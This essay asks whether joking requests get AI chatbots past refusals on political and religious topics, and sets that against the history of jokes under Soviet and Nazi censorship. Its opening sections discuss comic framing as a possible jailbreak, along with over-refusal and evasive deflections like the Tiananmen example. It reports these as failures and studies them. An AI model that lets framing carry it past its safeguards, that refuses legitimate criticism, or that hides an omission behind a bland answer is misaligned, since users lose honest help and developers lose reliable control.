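# Jokes under censorship and jokes from AI models: whether comic framing gets past refusals on politics and religion

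## What a refusal is, and what it would mean for a joke to get past it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a request. The companies that build these models train them to refuse some requests, sometimes including political and religious ones. People who lived under state censorship often joked about what they could not say openly. Their jokes were part of what the political scientist James C. Scott called the hidden transcript, which is what subordinates say about the powerful when the powerful can't hear them. Some people now think joking works in a similar way with language models, so that a user who asks for satire, parody or a roast (a string of comic insults) will get what the model would refuse to write if asked plainly.

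Suppose a user wants a model to criticise a head of state. The user could make a direct request for a critical essay, stating plainly what they want with no fictional or comic setting. They could instead ask for a limerick mocking the same person, or ask for the essay in a message written as a joke. Both alternatives are called comic framing, but the first asks the model to write something comic, while the second asks for an ordinary essay in a comic way.

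If a model declines to write an essay but writes a limerick on the same subject, the most likely explanation may be that the limerick is milder. But if it declines a serious request for the essay and writes the same essay when the user asks jokingly, the output is no milder, so the tone of the request probably made the difference.

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about the same forty leaders and institutions. The Board described both as direct requests, meaning that neither tried to trick the model, but only the flyer request is direct under the narrower definition above. The two also differ in purpose as well as humour, since a flyer is for use at a protest and a limerick need not be for anything.

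### Where refusals come from

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has little tendency to decline requests. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on graded answers. Human raters or another model score the replies, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the graders reward declining a certain kind of request, the model becomes more likely to decline such requests. It learns this behavior from examples and has to generalize to requests that were not among them.

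Written rules guide the grading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company intends its models to behave, with short examples of good and bad replies. The version described here dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised it in December 2025 and August 2026, but the changes it announced in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities, and none concern satire. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a counterpart called *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. It generally favors trained judgement over strict rules, because rules don't cover every case, but it acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate. It also says that excessive caution has real downsides.

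Neither company presents its document as a description of what its models actually do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the rules partly a target and gives several reasons why models miss it: training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong lesson by accident, and can never cover every situation. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, found that the best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored an average of 84% against Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, but the scores are a reason not to infer what a model will do from what its developer has written.

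Some refusals come from outside the model. Companies run separate filters that block requests or replies, and they add standing instructions that the user may never see. The Oversight Board switched off the optional filters that Google and Microsoft offer with their cloud services and still recorded refusals, so those came from the models themselves. Someone using a chatbot on a phone may meet further restrictions that these results don't cover.

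The usual word for all of this is "guardrail". *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines guardrails as predefined rules and operational protocols that govern a model's behaviour. A wider definition, which covers any trained habit, rule or filter that makes a model refuse or deflect, is more useful because many refusals come from habits that nobody wrote down as a rule.

### Why one wording fails and another succeeds

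The developer often wants the wording of a request to affect the model's response. Under the Model Spec, a model should write a persuasive speech for a political candidate when the audience is broad, but should decline to write a letter that plays on a named neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It should calculate the volume of a sphere that the user describes as a bomb, but should refuse the same calculation once the user announces a plan to build a bomb, because the stated purpose has changed.

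Comic requests get some of this latitude by design. By default, OpenAI's models should not abuse people, but a user who asks to be roasted overrides that default, and this is OpenAI's example of a request that should take priority over a lower-ranking rule. A user writing a satirical news story may also have the model invent official statistics, because readers of satire don't expect them to be true. Other rules have no such exceptions. The Model Spec treats disguised forbidden content, such as text written backwards or in cipher, the same as the content itself. OpenAI does not list jokes among the disguises, but the same reasoning would seem to cover a dangerous instruction with a punchline attached.

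Other differences are unintended. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave unexpectedly in a new setting. The argument that unusual wording defeats safety training starts from this point. Models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. The Oversight Board sent each of its requests five times for this reason. A single screenshot of a model refusing an essay and then writing a limerick is therefore weak evidence that the comic form made the difference.

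The wording of a request also does not reliably reveal what the user wants. Zheng and colleagues built a set of requests that each fit both a harmless motive and a harmful one. One is for classic jokes. A model given only that request cannot distinguish a humorist compiling a coffee-table book from someone who wants material to use against a particular group.

### Refusals, deflections and how researchers count them

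In a refusal, the assistant declines to do what the user asked. In a deflection, it withholds what the user asked for without saying so, by changing the subject or supplying a bland substitute. The Model Spec gives two example replies to a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and OpenAI classes both as failures. In the first, the assistant says that the matter is beyond its scope and proposes another topic. In the second, it describes the square's monuments and its place in national life but never mentions the killings of 1989. A reader who did not already know about the killings would think the question had been answered.

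Zheng and colleagues call something close to this "partial compliance", meaning a reply that looks cooperative but stays deliberately vague. In 3,840 judgements of model replies by 480 people, partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusal. That is a reasonable argument for using it on dangerous requests, but people may mind a deflection less partly because they do not notice it. OpenAI has also moved away from flat refusals. In September 2025 it changed the refusal style in its rules to what it calls safe completion, in which the model aims to be more helpful and open about where the boundary lies. Replies of this sort are harder to sort into "refused" and "answered".

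Researchers draw that line in different places, and the choice can change a result. The Oversight Board counted a limerick that contained no criticism of its target as a refusal, even if it rhymed perfectly well. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, sort replies into complete refusals, partial refusals (a disclaimer followed by some help), full answers and irrelevant output. Their refusal rate is

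complete refusals ÷ (complete refusals + partial refusals + full answers).

If a model gives 20 complete refusals, 30 partial refusals and 50 full answers, its refusal rate is 20%, because only complete refusals count. Counting the partial ones too would make it 50%. The study excludes by design omission through selective framing, which would include the Tiananmen reply about monuments.

A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden content. Some replies neither refuse nor contain that content, so the attack success rate can be lower than the share of attempts the model doesn't refuse. If 100 attempts end in 30 refusals, 30 deflections and 40 replies with the forbidden content, the model failed to refuse 70 times, but the attack success rate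 is 40%.

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a legitimate request. Yadav and colleagues treat political censorship by a model as one form of it. To test for it, they strip a politically sensitive request down to its topics and ask the model only whether it can answer questions about them. They count any refusal of the stripped request as censorship, since nothing harmful remains in it. They then compute a "susceptibility" score, which is one minus the ratio of the stripped refusal rate to the original one. A model that refused 40% of the full requests and 10% of the stripped ones would score 0.75, because its refusal rate fell by three quarters once the contentious wording was removed. The test probably understates censorship, because agreeing to discuss a topic is much easier than discussing it.

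### What the model is being asked to produce

Whether a refusal is an error depends on the content, and political and religious requests mix several kinds.

Requests for criticism of rulers most deserve an answer. The Oversight Board points out that international human rights law gives political speech particularly high protection and is incompatible with laws against criticising a government. Such laws are still common. Defamation is a crime in 160 countries, and some specifically punish insults to a monarch. "Lawful criticism" here therefore means speech that international standards protect, even if a court in Bangkok or Riyadh might punish it.

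Mockery of a doctrine or of a religion's founder is harder to classify. It targets an idea, or a figure who may have died centuries ago, whereas abuse of believers targets living people. The speaker may be a critic, a novelist or a lapsed believer. The Model Spec bans content that demeans people for their religion, and no user can override this ban. It still allows criticism of ideas and practices. If a user asks for reasons to put Christians in camps, for example, the model should decline and may offer to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life. Jokes about a founder fall between demeaning believers and criticizing ideas, because many believers take an insult to the founder as an insult to themselves. A model trained to avoid insulting believers may well avoid jokes about the founder too.

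Incitement urges people to violence or other harm, and the Oversight Board holds that platforms should remove it even when the subject is political. Comedy can also blur the line between incitement and other political speech. Depicting violence against a leader falls well short of endorsing it, but one request in the Board's tests was for a satirical limerick that did either.

Most jailbreak research concerns dangerous instructions, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer, rather than jokes. OpenAI's revised rules, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), support open debate on controversial subjects but rule out detailed directions for building a bomb. Working directions are just as dangerous in a comic sketch as in a manual, and nearly everyone agrees that a model should withhold them. A joke about a president contains no such directions, and many people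 think the model should write it. We can therefore learn little about satire from a high attack success rate for weapons instructions, beyond the fact that framing can affect a model's behaviour.

### Three things "it works" could mean

In its weakest sense, the claim that comic framing works means only that a model refuses comic requests less often than direct ones. This is also the easiest sense to measure, because a researcher can give the same model both kinds of request about the same targets and compare the refusal rates.

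Getting past a refusal might mean that the user gets the same substance the refused essay would have contained. If that essay would have accused the head of state of jailing two editors and emptying a pension fund, a limerick about the leader's vanity and hats contains none of that substance, even if the model writes it readily. A limerick that names the editors contains part of it. The joking request for an essay can pass this test in full, because the model still returns an essay. Applying the test requires comparing the contents of the responses as well as counting refusals.

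Getting past a refusal might also mean getting the model to produce something its developer meant to withhold. Comic framing is a jailbreak only in this sense. OpenAI's published rules allow political criticism for a general audience, so a user who gets an OpenAI model to write an essay criticizing a leader by joking has got around an over-refusal without breaching the policy. If the developer had wanted the model to protect that leader, the same exchange would be a jailbreak, even if the criticism were entirely legitimate.

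This last sense requires knowing what the developer intended, and a model's statements about its own rules are unreliable evidence of that. The Oversight Board found models that cited general policies against criticising named leaders, then criticised other named leaders on request without mentioning a policy. Published rules are better evidence where they exist, though they rarely address specific jokes about a given ruler or prophet.

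## How jokes carried criticism past state censors

Scott developed the idea of the hidden transcript in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), a comparative book about slaves, serfs, untouchables and other people who could not safely answer back. In front of a master or an official, they mostly said what he expected to hear. Scott called this the public transcript, and what they said among themselves the hidden transcript. American Anthropologist's *Theorizing Everyday Resistance and Political Transformation* presents hidden transcripts as evidence against "false consciousness", the theory that subordinate people come to believe in the order that keeps them down. A serf who praises the landlord to his face and mocks him at home doesn't believe the praise.

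Some criticism also reaches the public in disguise. Scott grouped disguised speech with quiet practical acts such as poaching, desertion and tax evasion, and called both infrapolitics. In the book's seventh chapter, *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups*, he compares it to infrared light, which people can't see. Each quiet act has an open counterpart with much the same aim. Soldiers who want to stop fighting can slip away one by one instead of mutinying, peasants who want land can settle on it a few at a time instead of invading it in a crowd, and people who despise a ruler can pass on rumours and tales of revenge instead of insulting him openly. Because nobody makes a public claim, the authorities have no declaration to answer and no leader to arrest.

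Scott also thought that nobody knows exactly where the boundary of permitted speech lies until someone tests it. An angry or reckless person says slightly more than usual. If that person goes unpunished, others say as much, and the boundary moves. A ruler can move it back by punishing someone as an example. An ambiguous joke is a fairly safe way to test the boundary, because the teller can claim the harmless meaning if the reaction is bad.

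### Hiding the speaker and hiding the message

In *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989), Scott distinguished two main kinds of disguise, one of which hides the speaker but leaves the message clear. In the "Captain Swing" disturbances of the 1830s, English farm labourers came at night, disguised and carrying torches, and demanded the destruction of threshing machines. Farmers knew what the visitors wanted but not who they were. Rumour gives the same protection without a physical disguise, since it has, in Scott's words, "no apparent producer but scores of eager retailers".

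The other kind hides the message but not the speaker. Scott's examples include the trickster tales of slaves and peasants, in which Brer Rabbit or the Malay mouse-deer outwits a stronger animal. A storyteller could perform these in front of anyone because on the surface they were about animals. Euphemism can hide a message in a single sentence. Arsonists in early eighteenth-century France threatened rich farmers and landowners with phrases such as "I will light your pipe", or promised to have them woken by a red cock.

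No landowner would have misunderstood the red cock, but Scott argues that the euphemism still helped because it left the speaker an "avenue of retreat". Authorities react faster and harder to open defiance than to behaviour they can overlook. Scott compares two tenants who owe the same rent. One is late, while the other announces that he isn't paying because the land is rightfully his. The landlord can be patient with the first and lose only money, but patience with the second looks like giving up the land. Deniability therefore protects the speaker partly by giving the powerful an excuse to do nothing. It protects much less against a police force that wants an arrest and doesn't need proof.

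Political jokes can disguise both their author and their message. Listeners know who told the joke but not who made it up. The teller can say he heard it somewhere, which is usually true, and he can't name the original source because the person who told him had also heard it somewhere. Many jokes also leave the listener to work out the point. If a listener disapproves, the teller can claim not to have seen the political meaning or say he was only joking.

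### Aesopian language

Russian writers hid messages from censors so often that they had a name for the practice, "Aesopian language", after the Greek teller of animal fables. The phrase came into use in the 1860s, and Russians usually credit it to the satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin. *On the Beneficence of Censorship* (Loseff, 1984) explains how the practice worked. Its author, the poet Lev Loseff, had written this way himself before leaving Leningrad in 1976. The book's epigraph comes from Gogol's story "The Nose", in which a newspaper clerk refuses a customer's strange advertisement because a seemingly harmless notice about a runaway black poodle, placed the week before, had turned out to be about the treasurer of some institution.

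Loseff divided the devices in an Aesopian text into screens, which conceal the forbidden meaning from the censor, and markers, which alert the reader to it. One device can be both, as in the title of Bella Akhmadulina's poem "Saint Bartholomew's Night". The poem is ostensibly about the massacre of French Protestants in 1572 and the children born near it, but Loseff reads it as a poem about growing up amid Stalin's terror. The title is a screen because it places the killing in sixteenth-century France, and a marker because educated Russians used the phrase for mass murder in general. Akhmadulina adds smaller markers. She calls the victims "executed", which fits Stalin's prisoners better than people killed by a mob, and she ends by calling thirty thousand dead Huguenots a trifle, leaving the reader to make the comparison with the far larger Soviet total.

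To explain why a censor would miss this, Loseff borrowed the idea of noise from information theory, where it means anything that interferes with a message. In literature, noise includes clumsy writing. The text an author submits can be written as

T = Tc + Tnc + N

where Tc is the material the censor accepts, Tnc is the material he forbids, and N is noise. An ideal censor strikes out Tnc and passes the rest. He leaves the noise alone because his job is to stop forbidden information, and bad writing is a matter for the critics. The author's one chance is therefore to make Tnc look like N. The censor sees an odd digression or a badly chosen word and lets it through, while the reader wonders why a good writer would make such a mistake and starts looking for the reason.

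Loseff's main example of success is Arkady Belinkov's *Yury Tynyanov*, a long attack on despotism that passed the censors in two editions as a study of a Soviet novelist and scholar. Belinkov wrote in a chatty style unusual for literary history, which the censors apparently took for a fault of tone. He also relied on their ignorance. He insulted Mikhail Sholokhov, the regime's favourite novelist, with two words that were not in the standard dictionaries, "Vendean" and an obscure Cossack word for an orderly. The Vendée was a centre of revolt against the French Revolution, and Sholokhov had written about the Cossacks who fought the Bolsheviks.

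Censors also made mistakes because the system they worked in was disorganized. An essay in The New York Review of Books compares totalitarian censorship to an overcomplicated machine that often breaks down, with competing departments, contradictory instructions, and much depending on the dictator's changing moods. Some of the criticism that reached print may have got through more because of this confusion than because of the writer's skill.

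Stories about animals and children made good screens for criticism. Loseff describes a poem in the magazine *Happy Pictures* about a starling that flies abroad to escape the frost. It lives well there but misses its friends and even, a little, the cat that used to hunt it. Adult readers understood the starling to represent the writers and scholars who were emigrating. "Frost" was a familiar metaphor for political repression, and a reader who recognized it could easily have guessed what the cat stood for.

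The starling is funny, but Loseff warns against treating Aesopian language as a branch of comedy. Some of his examples are solemn. Andrei Voznesensky's "Shame" (1967) expresses outrage at censorship in Greece, and Soviet readers understood that it was also about their own country. A historical setting can also hide criticism without a joke, and plenty of satire criticizes its target openly.

Readers could decode all this only because they already knew what the writer was hinting at. In 1906 a satirical magazine mocked Durnovo, the interior minister, in a fable about a peasant who drives a pig out of the oats. Durnovo's name resembles the Russian word the fable uses for the pig's mischief, but only readers who had heard that he was involved in illegal oats trading saw the point. Loseff concluded that readers learn nothing new from Aesopian literature but enjoy watching a writer outwit the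 state, which he compares to watching a tightrope walker.

That conclusion seems too strong. Belinkov quoted an old Soviet encyclopedia entry, no longer in use, which said that Russian peasants fought Napoleon's troops in 1812 to protect their belongings, not out of patriotism. Official accounts of the later war against Germany heavily stressed the patriotism of peasant partisans, so many readers probably learned something from the quotation. Even a reader who knows every fact may never have put two of them side by side, as Akhmadulina's poem does with the massacre and the terror. But Loseff is right about most short hints and nicknames. A listener who heard Stalin called "the boss" or "the one with the whiskers" learned something about the speaker but nothing about Stalin.

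A blank sheet of paper is the extreme case. Colombo writes in *Звездочки в Сатурне* ("Stars in Saturn") that Russian police arrested a girl for holding one up in opposition to the war, and that everybody understands what is written on it. In an old Soviet joke with the same plot, the police seize a man for handing out leaflets, find that the leaflets are blank, and ask him why. He replies that there is no need to write anything because everyone already knows.

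Colombo traces this skill to the late Soviet period, when people were so used to hidden meanings that they found them even where the author had intended none. As a result, thrillers by thoroughly loyal writers gained a reputation for dissent. Hidden meanings can also be lost over time. Russian Life (2023) quotes a speaker who is unhappy about returning to them because such work ages quickly and soon needs many footnotes.

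### A joke about Lenin

Loseff records a joke from the 1960s or later, when jokes about Lenin were multiplying. Lenin knocks on the door of his wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya. She asks who is there, and he answers, "It's me, Vovka-morkovka." Vovka is a pet name for Vladimir, and *morkovka* means carrot, so the answer is a nursery rhyme on his name.

Taken literally, the joke is only about a man who knocks on his wife's door and calls himself something silly. There is no mention of the Party, the prison camps or the shortage of meat, and no claim about Lenin that a historian could check.

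The listener already knows the Lenin of statues and schoolbooks, and Krupskaya as his comrade in the revolution. Official writing treated the couple with almost religious reverence, and the joke depends on the sudden drop from that tone to a childish rhyme with a sexual hint. Loseff points out that it has no plot to retell in another language, which is why it isn't funny in English. The joke presents a sacred figure as an ordinary, slightly ridiculous husband, without arguing against him. A listener who laughs admits to finding Lenin ridiculous too, so teller and listener each learn this about the other without either saying it.

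The joke names Lenin, so the teller can't deny that it is about him, which is why Loseff says that jokes only verge on the Aesopian. The teller can still deny having invented it, and can deny meaning any harm, since the nickname is affectionate and the words are suitable for young children. To pursue the case, an investigator would have to explain what was wrong with the carrot, and would have to state the insult in his own report more plainly than the teller had.

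Another of Loseff's examples hides the subject. Two friends are talking on a telephone that may be tapped. One is bored and asks for something to read, and the other offers "Old Man Arkhip and Lyonka", a Maxim Gorky story that every Soviet reader knew well. The Russian title, "Ded Arkhip i Lyonka", puns on *Arkhipelag GULAG*, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's banned history of the labour camps. Gorky's respectability is the screen, and the marker is the absurdity of offering a bored friend a story he has known for years. Anyone listening could identify both speakers but would hear only an offer to lend a classic. In the Lenin joke, by contrast, the subject is obvious but nobody can find the author.

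The Lenin joke also didn't have to be written down, because it is short enough to remember after one hearing and repeat in a few seconds. A poem had to go through an editor and a censor before it reached the public, and both could be blamed if it caused trouble. Censors read Aesopian poems and approved them, but nobody submitted spoken jokes like this one for approval.

The lack of written traces protected the tellers, but it makes their jokes hard to study. Scott writes that people who practise infrapolitics conceal it, and so remove much of the evidence that might convince a historian it took place. The surviving jokes were eventually written down by someone, such as an informer, a diarist or an emigrant like Loseff, and may not be typical of the jokes people told.

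### The licensed fool

Some people could mock a ruler openly, in front of him and under their own names. The best known were the fools, or jesters, at the courts of European kings. In *The Praise of Folly*, Erasmus has Folly observe that words that would get a wise man killed delight a king when a fool says them. Fools could speak this way because they were supposed to lack sense. A king might look weak if he took a minister's advice, but he could laugh at the same advice from a fool and then quietly follow it. Erasmus used the same licence by having Folly voice his complaints about the clergy, and Loseff counts the book as Aesopian in intent.

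A court fool could joke safely only as long as the ruler allowed it. Archibald Armstrong, jester to James I and Charles I of England, lost his post in 1638 after taunting Archbishop Laud about the Scottish revolt against Laud's new prayer book. Armstrong had joked about powerful men for years, but this joke was about a policy that was failing at the time.

Carnival gave a whole town a similar licence for a few days. People wore masks, mocked their superiors and acted out a world in which servants ruled. The historian Ranajit Guha, whom Scott discusses, emphasised that those in power authorised and prescribed such rituals. Scott thought the rituals were less tame than this suggests, and noted that several revolts began during them.

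The Soviet state licensed humour too. Its satirical magazine *Krokodil*, which had enormous print runs, attacked lazy managers, drunkards and Western politicians, but not the Soviet leader of the day. Citizens could read jokes about corrupt factory directors because the state had approved that target, but they could also hear forbidden jokes about Brezhnev.

### Disputes over Scott's account

Scott's critics mostly doubt that hidden and public speech separate as neatly as he suggests. Timothy Mitchell's *Everyday Metaphors of Power* (1990) argues that Scott's earlier book about class conflict in a Malaysian village, *Weapons of the Weak*, treats power as something that constrains people's behaviour from outside but leaves their minds free. If power also shapes what people find natural or can imagine wanting, it shapes what they say in private too. For example, a villager might curse a particular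 landlord in private without questioning whether there should be landlords.

Susan Gal, a linguistic anthropologist, made a related objection in *Language and the "Arts of Resistance"* (1995). She rejected the idea that people express their true selves in private and wear a mask in public. People talking among friends are also performing for an audience and following its conventions. Someone who tells Lenin jokes in a kitchen may exaggerate his contempt because his friends enjoy it, just as he exaggerates his loyalty at a Party meeting, so neither performance simply reveals what he believes.

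Scott partly answers this in the 1990 book, where he says that people also punish each other offstage. Workers shun a colleague who works too fast, and prisoners beat an informer. The hidden transcript is therefore also speech under pressure, though the pressures are different. He conceded more in an interview with Ferron and Oger, in *When the revolution becomes the State it becomes my enemy again*, where he agreed that his division between dominant and dominated people was too simple. He said that every layer of a group has hidden transcripts, and that even ordinary politeness conceals opinions.

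This concession answers the objection, but if everyone hides opinions from someone, a hidden transcript is not in itself evidence of oppression. Comparing what the same people say to different audiences, and what each audience can do to them if displeased, is still informative. Explaining political jokes takes little more than that. The explanation requires only that the speaker would have been afraid to repeat at the meeting what he said in the kitchen, even if it wasn't his deepest belief.

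The powerful also use disguise, as Scott accepted in Vinthagen (2020), *Interview with James C. Scott*. His example was the state of Massachusetts, which wanted to spend less on welfare without a public fight over the law. It made the forms longer and the office hours less convenient, and many applicants gave up. Loseff gives a Soviet example. At a televised holiday concert in November 1975, while many Jews were trying to emigrate, the Jewish singer Iosif Kobzon performed a half-forgotten song about birds that fly to distant lands and a singer who prefers to stay at home. The cameras showed government leaders applauding. Nobody on stage mentioned Jews, but according to Loseff, millions of viewers understood at once that loyal Jews could do well in the Soviet Union.

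Ortner, in *Resistance and the Problem of Ethnographic Refusal*, complained that many of the most influential studies of resistance lack an ethnographic perspective, meaning an attempt to understand another way of life from close up. The charge doesn't fit Scott's Malaysian research very well, since he spent two years in the village he studied. It fits *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* better, since that book draws its examples from several continents and centuries. A reader who knows only that a slave's folktale and a Soviet office joke may both be disguised criticism still knows little about either.

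The shortage of evidence is probably a more serious difficulty. Scott admits that disguised speech is easier to interpret when the historian can compare it with private talk or with texts from a later, freer time. Without them, he says, the historian has to search for guilty meanings much as an experienced censor would. Colombo's loyal thriller writers show how that search can go wrong. The problem is smaller for Soviet jokes than for medieval folktales, because many people who told the jokes later lived where they could explain what they had meant.

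Scott also limited the scope of his theory. Vinthagen asked him whether everyday resistance must be hidden, since people in countries such as Sweden and the United States often resist openly in small ways. Scott replied that by his definition it must. He added that where citizens have legal rights of expression and can use them without severe consequences, they have much less reason to disguise their resistance, and hiding it is in a sense less honourable.

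## Whether joking was safe, and what it achieved

A joke-teller's excuses protected him only if the authorities accepted them. Police and court records give some idea of how often they did. This varied greatly between countries, and within one country the penalty could go from no punishment to death in a few years.

### Stalin's joke-tellers

In 1921 Anatoly Lunacharsky, the first Soviet commissar of enlightenment, said that a revolutionary government could no more allow free printed propaganda than it could let everybody run around with guns. New East Digital Archive, which quotes him, says officials had extended this thinking to jokes by the 1930s. A delegate to the 1934 Writers' Congress described the approved purpose of comedy as using laughter to kill enemies and correct loyal citizens. Any other political joke counted as "anti-Soviet agitation" under Article 58-10 of the criminal code.

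An essay on the website Master and Margarita says the deliberate repression of jokes began after Stalin's forced collectivisation of farming in 1929–32, which had caused famine and made him enemies inside the Party. According to The Critical Flame's *The Jokes Always Saved Us*, a directive in March 1935 put telling political jokes in the same category as leaking state secrets. Officials thought the jokes so likely to spread that prosecutors sometimes left them out of the trial record. This makes the cases harder for historians to count, because a file that omits the joke may not be identifiable as a joke case.

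The historian Jonathan Waterlow has studied the records of several hundred people whom the state convicted in the 1930s just for telling jokes. He reports in *More than Resistance* that they usually got ten years in the labour camps and sometimes as many as 25. According to The Moscow Times' *It's Only a Joke, Comrade!* (2019), his book on the subject draws on 273 criminal cases. Few of the tellers seem to have been active opponents of the regime. Almost none had a previous criminal record, and under questioning they were often shocked to learn that their jokes were a crime.

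Under Stalin, it was hard to test the limits of permitted speech in the way Scott described. In more than a quarter of Waterlow's cases, the arrest came over a year after the joke, and arrests clustered around state crackdowns on critical talk. Someone who told a joke in a calm month and wasn't arrested soon afterwards had therefore learned very little about whether it was safe.

Calling something a joke did not always help either, because witnesses could be persuaded to drop that defence. Waterlow describes how Nechai, a shop head at a radio factory who had won an award for productivity, walked into a workers' meeting and announced, "I've come to drink the workers' blood!" He was imitating the villains of Soviet propaganda. Some of those present defended the remark as a joke, but officials later persuaded everyone to call it the act of a "class-alien person".

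We can't judge from these files how risky a joke was, because they cover only the people who were caught and nobody knows how many jokes went unreported. Waterlow also uses sources that don't begin with an arrest. Newcastle University's *Book Review* (2020) lists official summaries of the public mood, diaries, visitors' accounts and the Harvard interviews with former Soviet citizens. Waterlow avoids the joke collections of the late Soviet period, which contain little about how anyone told the jokes.

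The penalties for joking fell after Stalin. A dispatch quoted in East View's *Question to Radio Armenia* describes a tougher line soon after Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964, but in its example the authorities called in a habitual joke-teller at his workplace and warned him that "this is not a season for political jokes". By the late 1970s people told strings of political jokes at parties. When the sociologist Christie Davies exchanged such jokes with Bulgarian colleagues in a crowded restaurant in the early 1980s, their only precaution was to call Brezhnev "Mister B".

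Davies (2007), in *Humour and Protest*, reports that there were fewer Soviet political jokes in the years of terror, roughly 1928 to 1956, than in the milder decades that followed, and that the number peaked around 1980. He uses this record to dispute the folklorist Alan Dundes's claim that more repressive regimes produce more political jokes, though he admits that some early jokes may have gone unrecorded. Many people seem to have kept quiet until joking became safer, which suggests that the comic form gave them little protection.

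### Nazi Germany, before and during the war

Hitler's government made malicious talk a crime on 21 March 1933, less than two months after he took office. The decree, which Facing History & Ourselves' *Spying on Family and Friends* (2023) prints in English, set a maximum of two years in prison in ordinary cases and a minimum of three months if the speaker made the statement publicly. Even a negligent statement could bring three months in prison or a fine. The government set up special courts to try these cases, and in December 1934 it replaced the decree with a permanent law, the *Heimtückegesetz*, usually translated as the malicious gossip law. AKENS, a research group on Nazism in Schleswig-Holstein, quotes its clause on "spiteful" and "inflammatory" remarks. The law also covered private remarks if the speaker should have expected them to spread, so it could apply to jokes told in private,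 since people usually repeat good jokes.

Sentences under this law could be short. The German website GVOON reproduces a March 1937 judgment in which a special court gave a man seven months for an offence committed while out drinking with a man he played cards with. In November 1939 another special court gave an unskilled labourer six months on two counts. GVOON also reproduces a case from East Germany in May 1953, when a court in Potsdam imposed three years' penal servitude for insulting the memory of a "great man", apparently Stalin, who had died that March. All of these people were punished for remarks that may not have been jokes, but the law treated jokes and other remarks alike.

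People who made nasty jokes about the Nazis were rarely denounced and mostly faced no consequences, according to Good, who wrote about one of the executions for the website Executed Today.

Good describes the case of Marianne Elise Kürchner, who worked in a Berlin armaments factory. She told a colleague a joke in which Hitler and Göring are standing on top of the Berlin radio tower. Hitler wants to make the Berliners smile, and Göring suggests that he jump. The colleague denounced her, and the state guillotined her in the summer of 1943. Josef Müller, a Catholic priest near Hildesheim, told a joke about a dying soldier who asks to see the people he is dying for. The nurses put a picture of Hitler on one side of him and one of Göring on the other, and he says that now he can die like Christ, between two criminals. The People's Court, which tried political offences, condemned Müller in July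 1944, and he was dead by mid-September.

Neither joke is much ruder than others that people told before the war. By 1943, however, prosecutors could bring a heavier charge by treating a joke about the leadership as an attack on the nation's will to fight. University of Oregon's *Wartime Repression 1939–1945* translates this offence as "demoralization" and counts it among the new crimes of the war. By the early 1940s, more than forty kinds of offence carried the death penalty. Gedenkstätte Plötzensee's *Reign of Judicial Terror*, from the memorial at the Berlin prison where the Nazis executed many of their opponents, describes how wartime law let judges impose death for almost anything.

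The available totals don't show how many people died for jokes, because they mix jokes with other offences. The special court in Hanover held an estimated 4,200 trials between 1933 and 1945, according to Zukunft heißt erinnern's *Special court Hanover*. Cases under the malicious gossip rules and the Reichstag fire decree were the most common before the war, and death sentences peaked at 59 in 1943. *‘State of Emergency’ and Configuration of Penal Justice* (2026) analyses a catalogue of around 10,000 special court cases from Munich. The People's Court heard more than 14,000 cases between 1937 and 1945 and sentenced over 5,000 people to death, according to *People's Court (Germany)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Those death sentences equal more than a third of its cases, but they include members of the armed resistance, so a joke-teller's chances may have been quite different.

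Germans joked about the punishments too. In one joke preserved by German History in Documents and Images, Goebbels holds a contest for the best political joke. First prize is five years in prison and third prize is a visit to the Gestapo's basement. These punishments were harsher than what the special courts typically imposed in 1937, but milder than what the People's Court typically imposed in 1943.

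### Jokes about religion

Medieval churchmen tolerated a good deal of mockery and produced much of it themselves. At the Feast of Fools, which many French cathedrals celebrated around New Year, junior clergy elected a mock bishop and parodied the services they sang all year. Parodies of the Mass also circulated in Latin, so their writers and most of their readers must have been educated in the Church. But the Council of Basel condemned the feast in 1435, and the theology faculty of Paris attacked it again ten years later. The faculty's letter quotes the feast's defenders, who compared people to wine casks that burst unless someone lets in air from time to time.

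Davies suggests why believers can enjoy such jokes. In a village where nearly everyone accepts the Church, a joke about a greedy priest threatens nobody, and the priest may repeat it himself. The same joke sounds different in a country where many people want to close the churches. Soviet activists staged their own blasphemous carnivals to weaken the Orthodox Church, and they presumably did not think the mockery would help preserve it by releasing tension.

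Stand-up comedians lack most of the protection that spoken jokes once had, because they perform under their own names and somebody usually films them. In June 2024 an Indonesian court sentenced the comedian Aulia Rakhman to seven months in prison for a routine about how many men named Muhammad are in jail. In India, police in Indore arrested Munawar Faruqui on 1 January 2021 after the son of a local politician accused him of insulting Hindu gods. Faruqui had barely started his show. He spent more than a month in jail without a conviction before the Supreme Court gave him bail.

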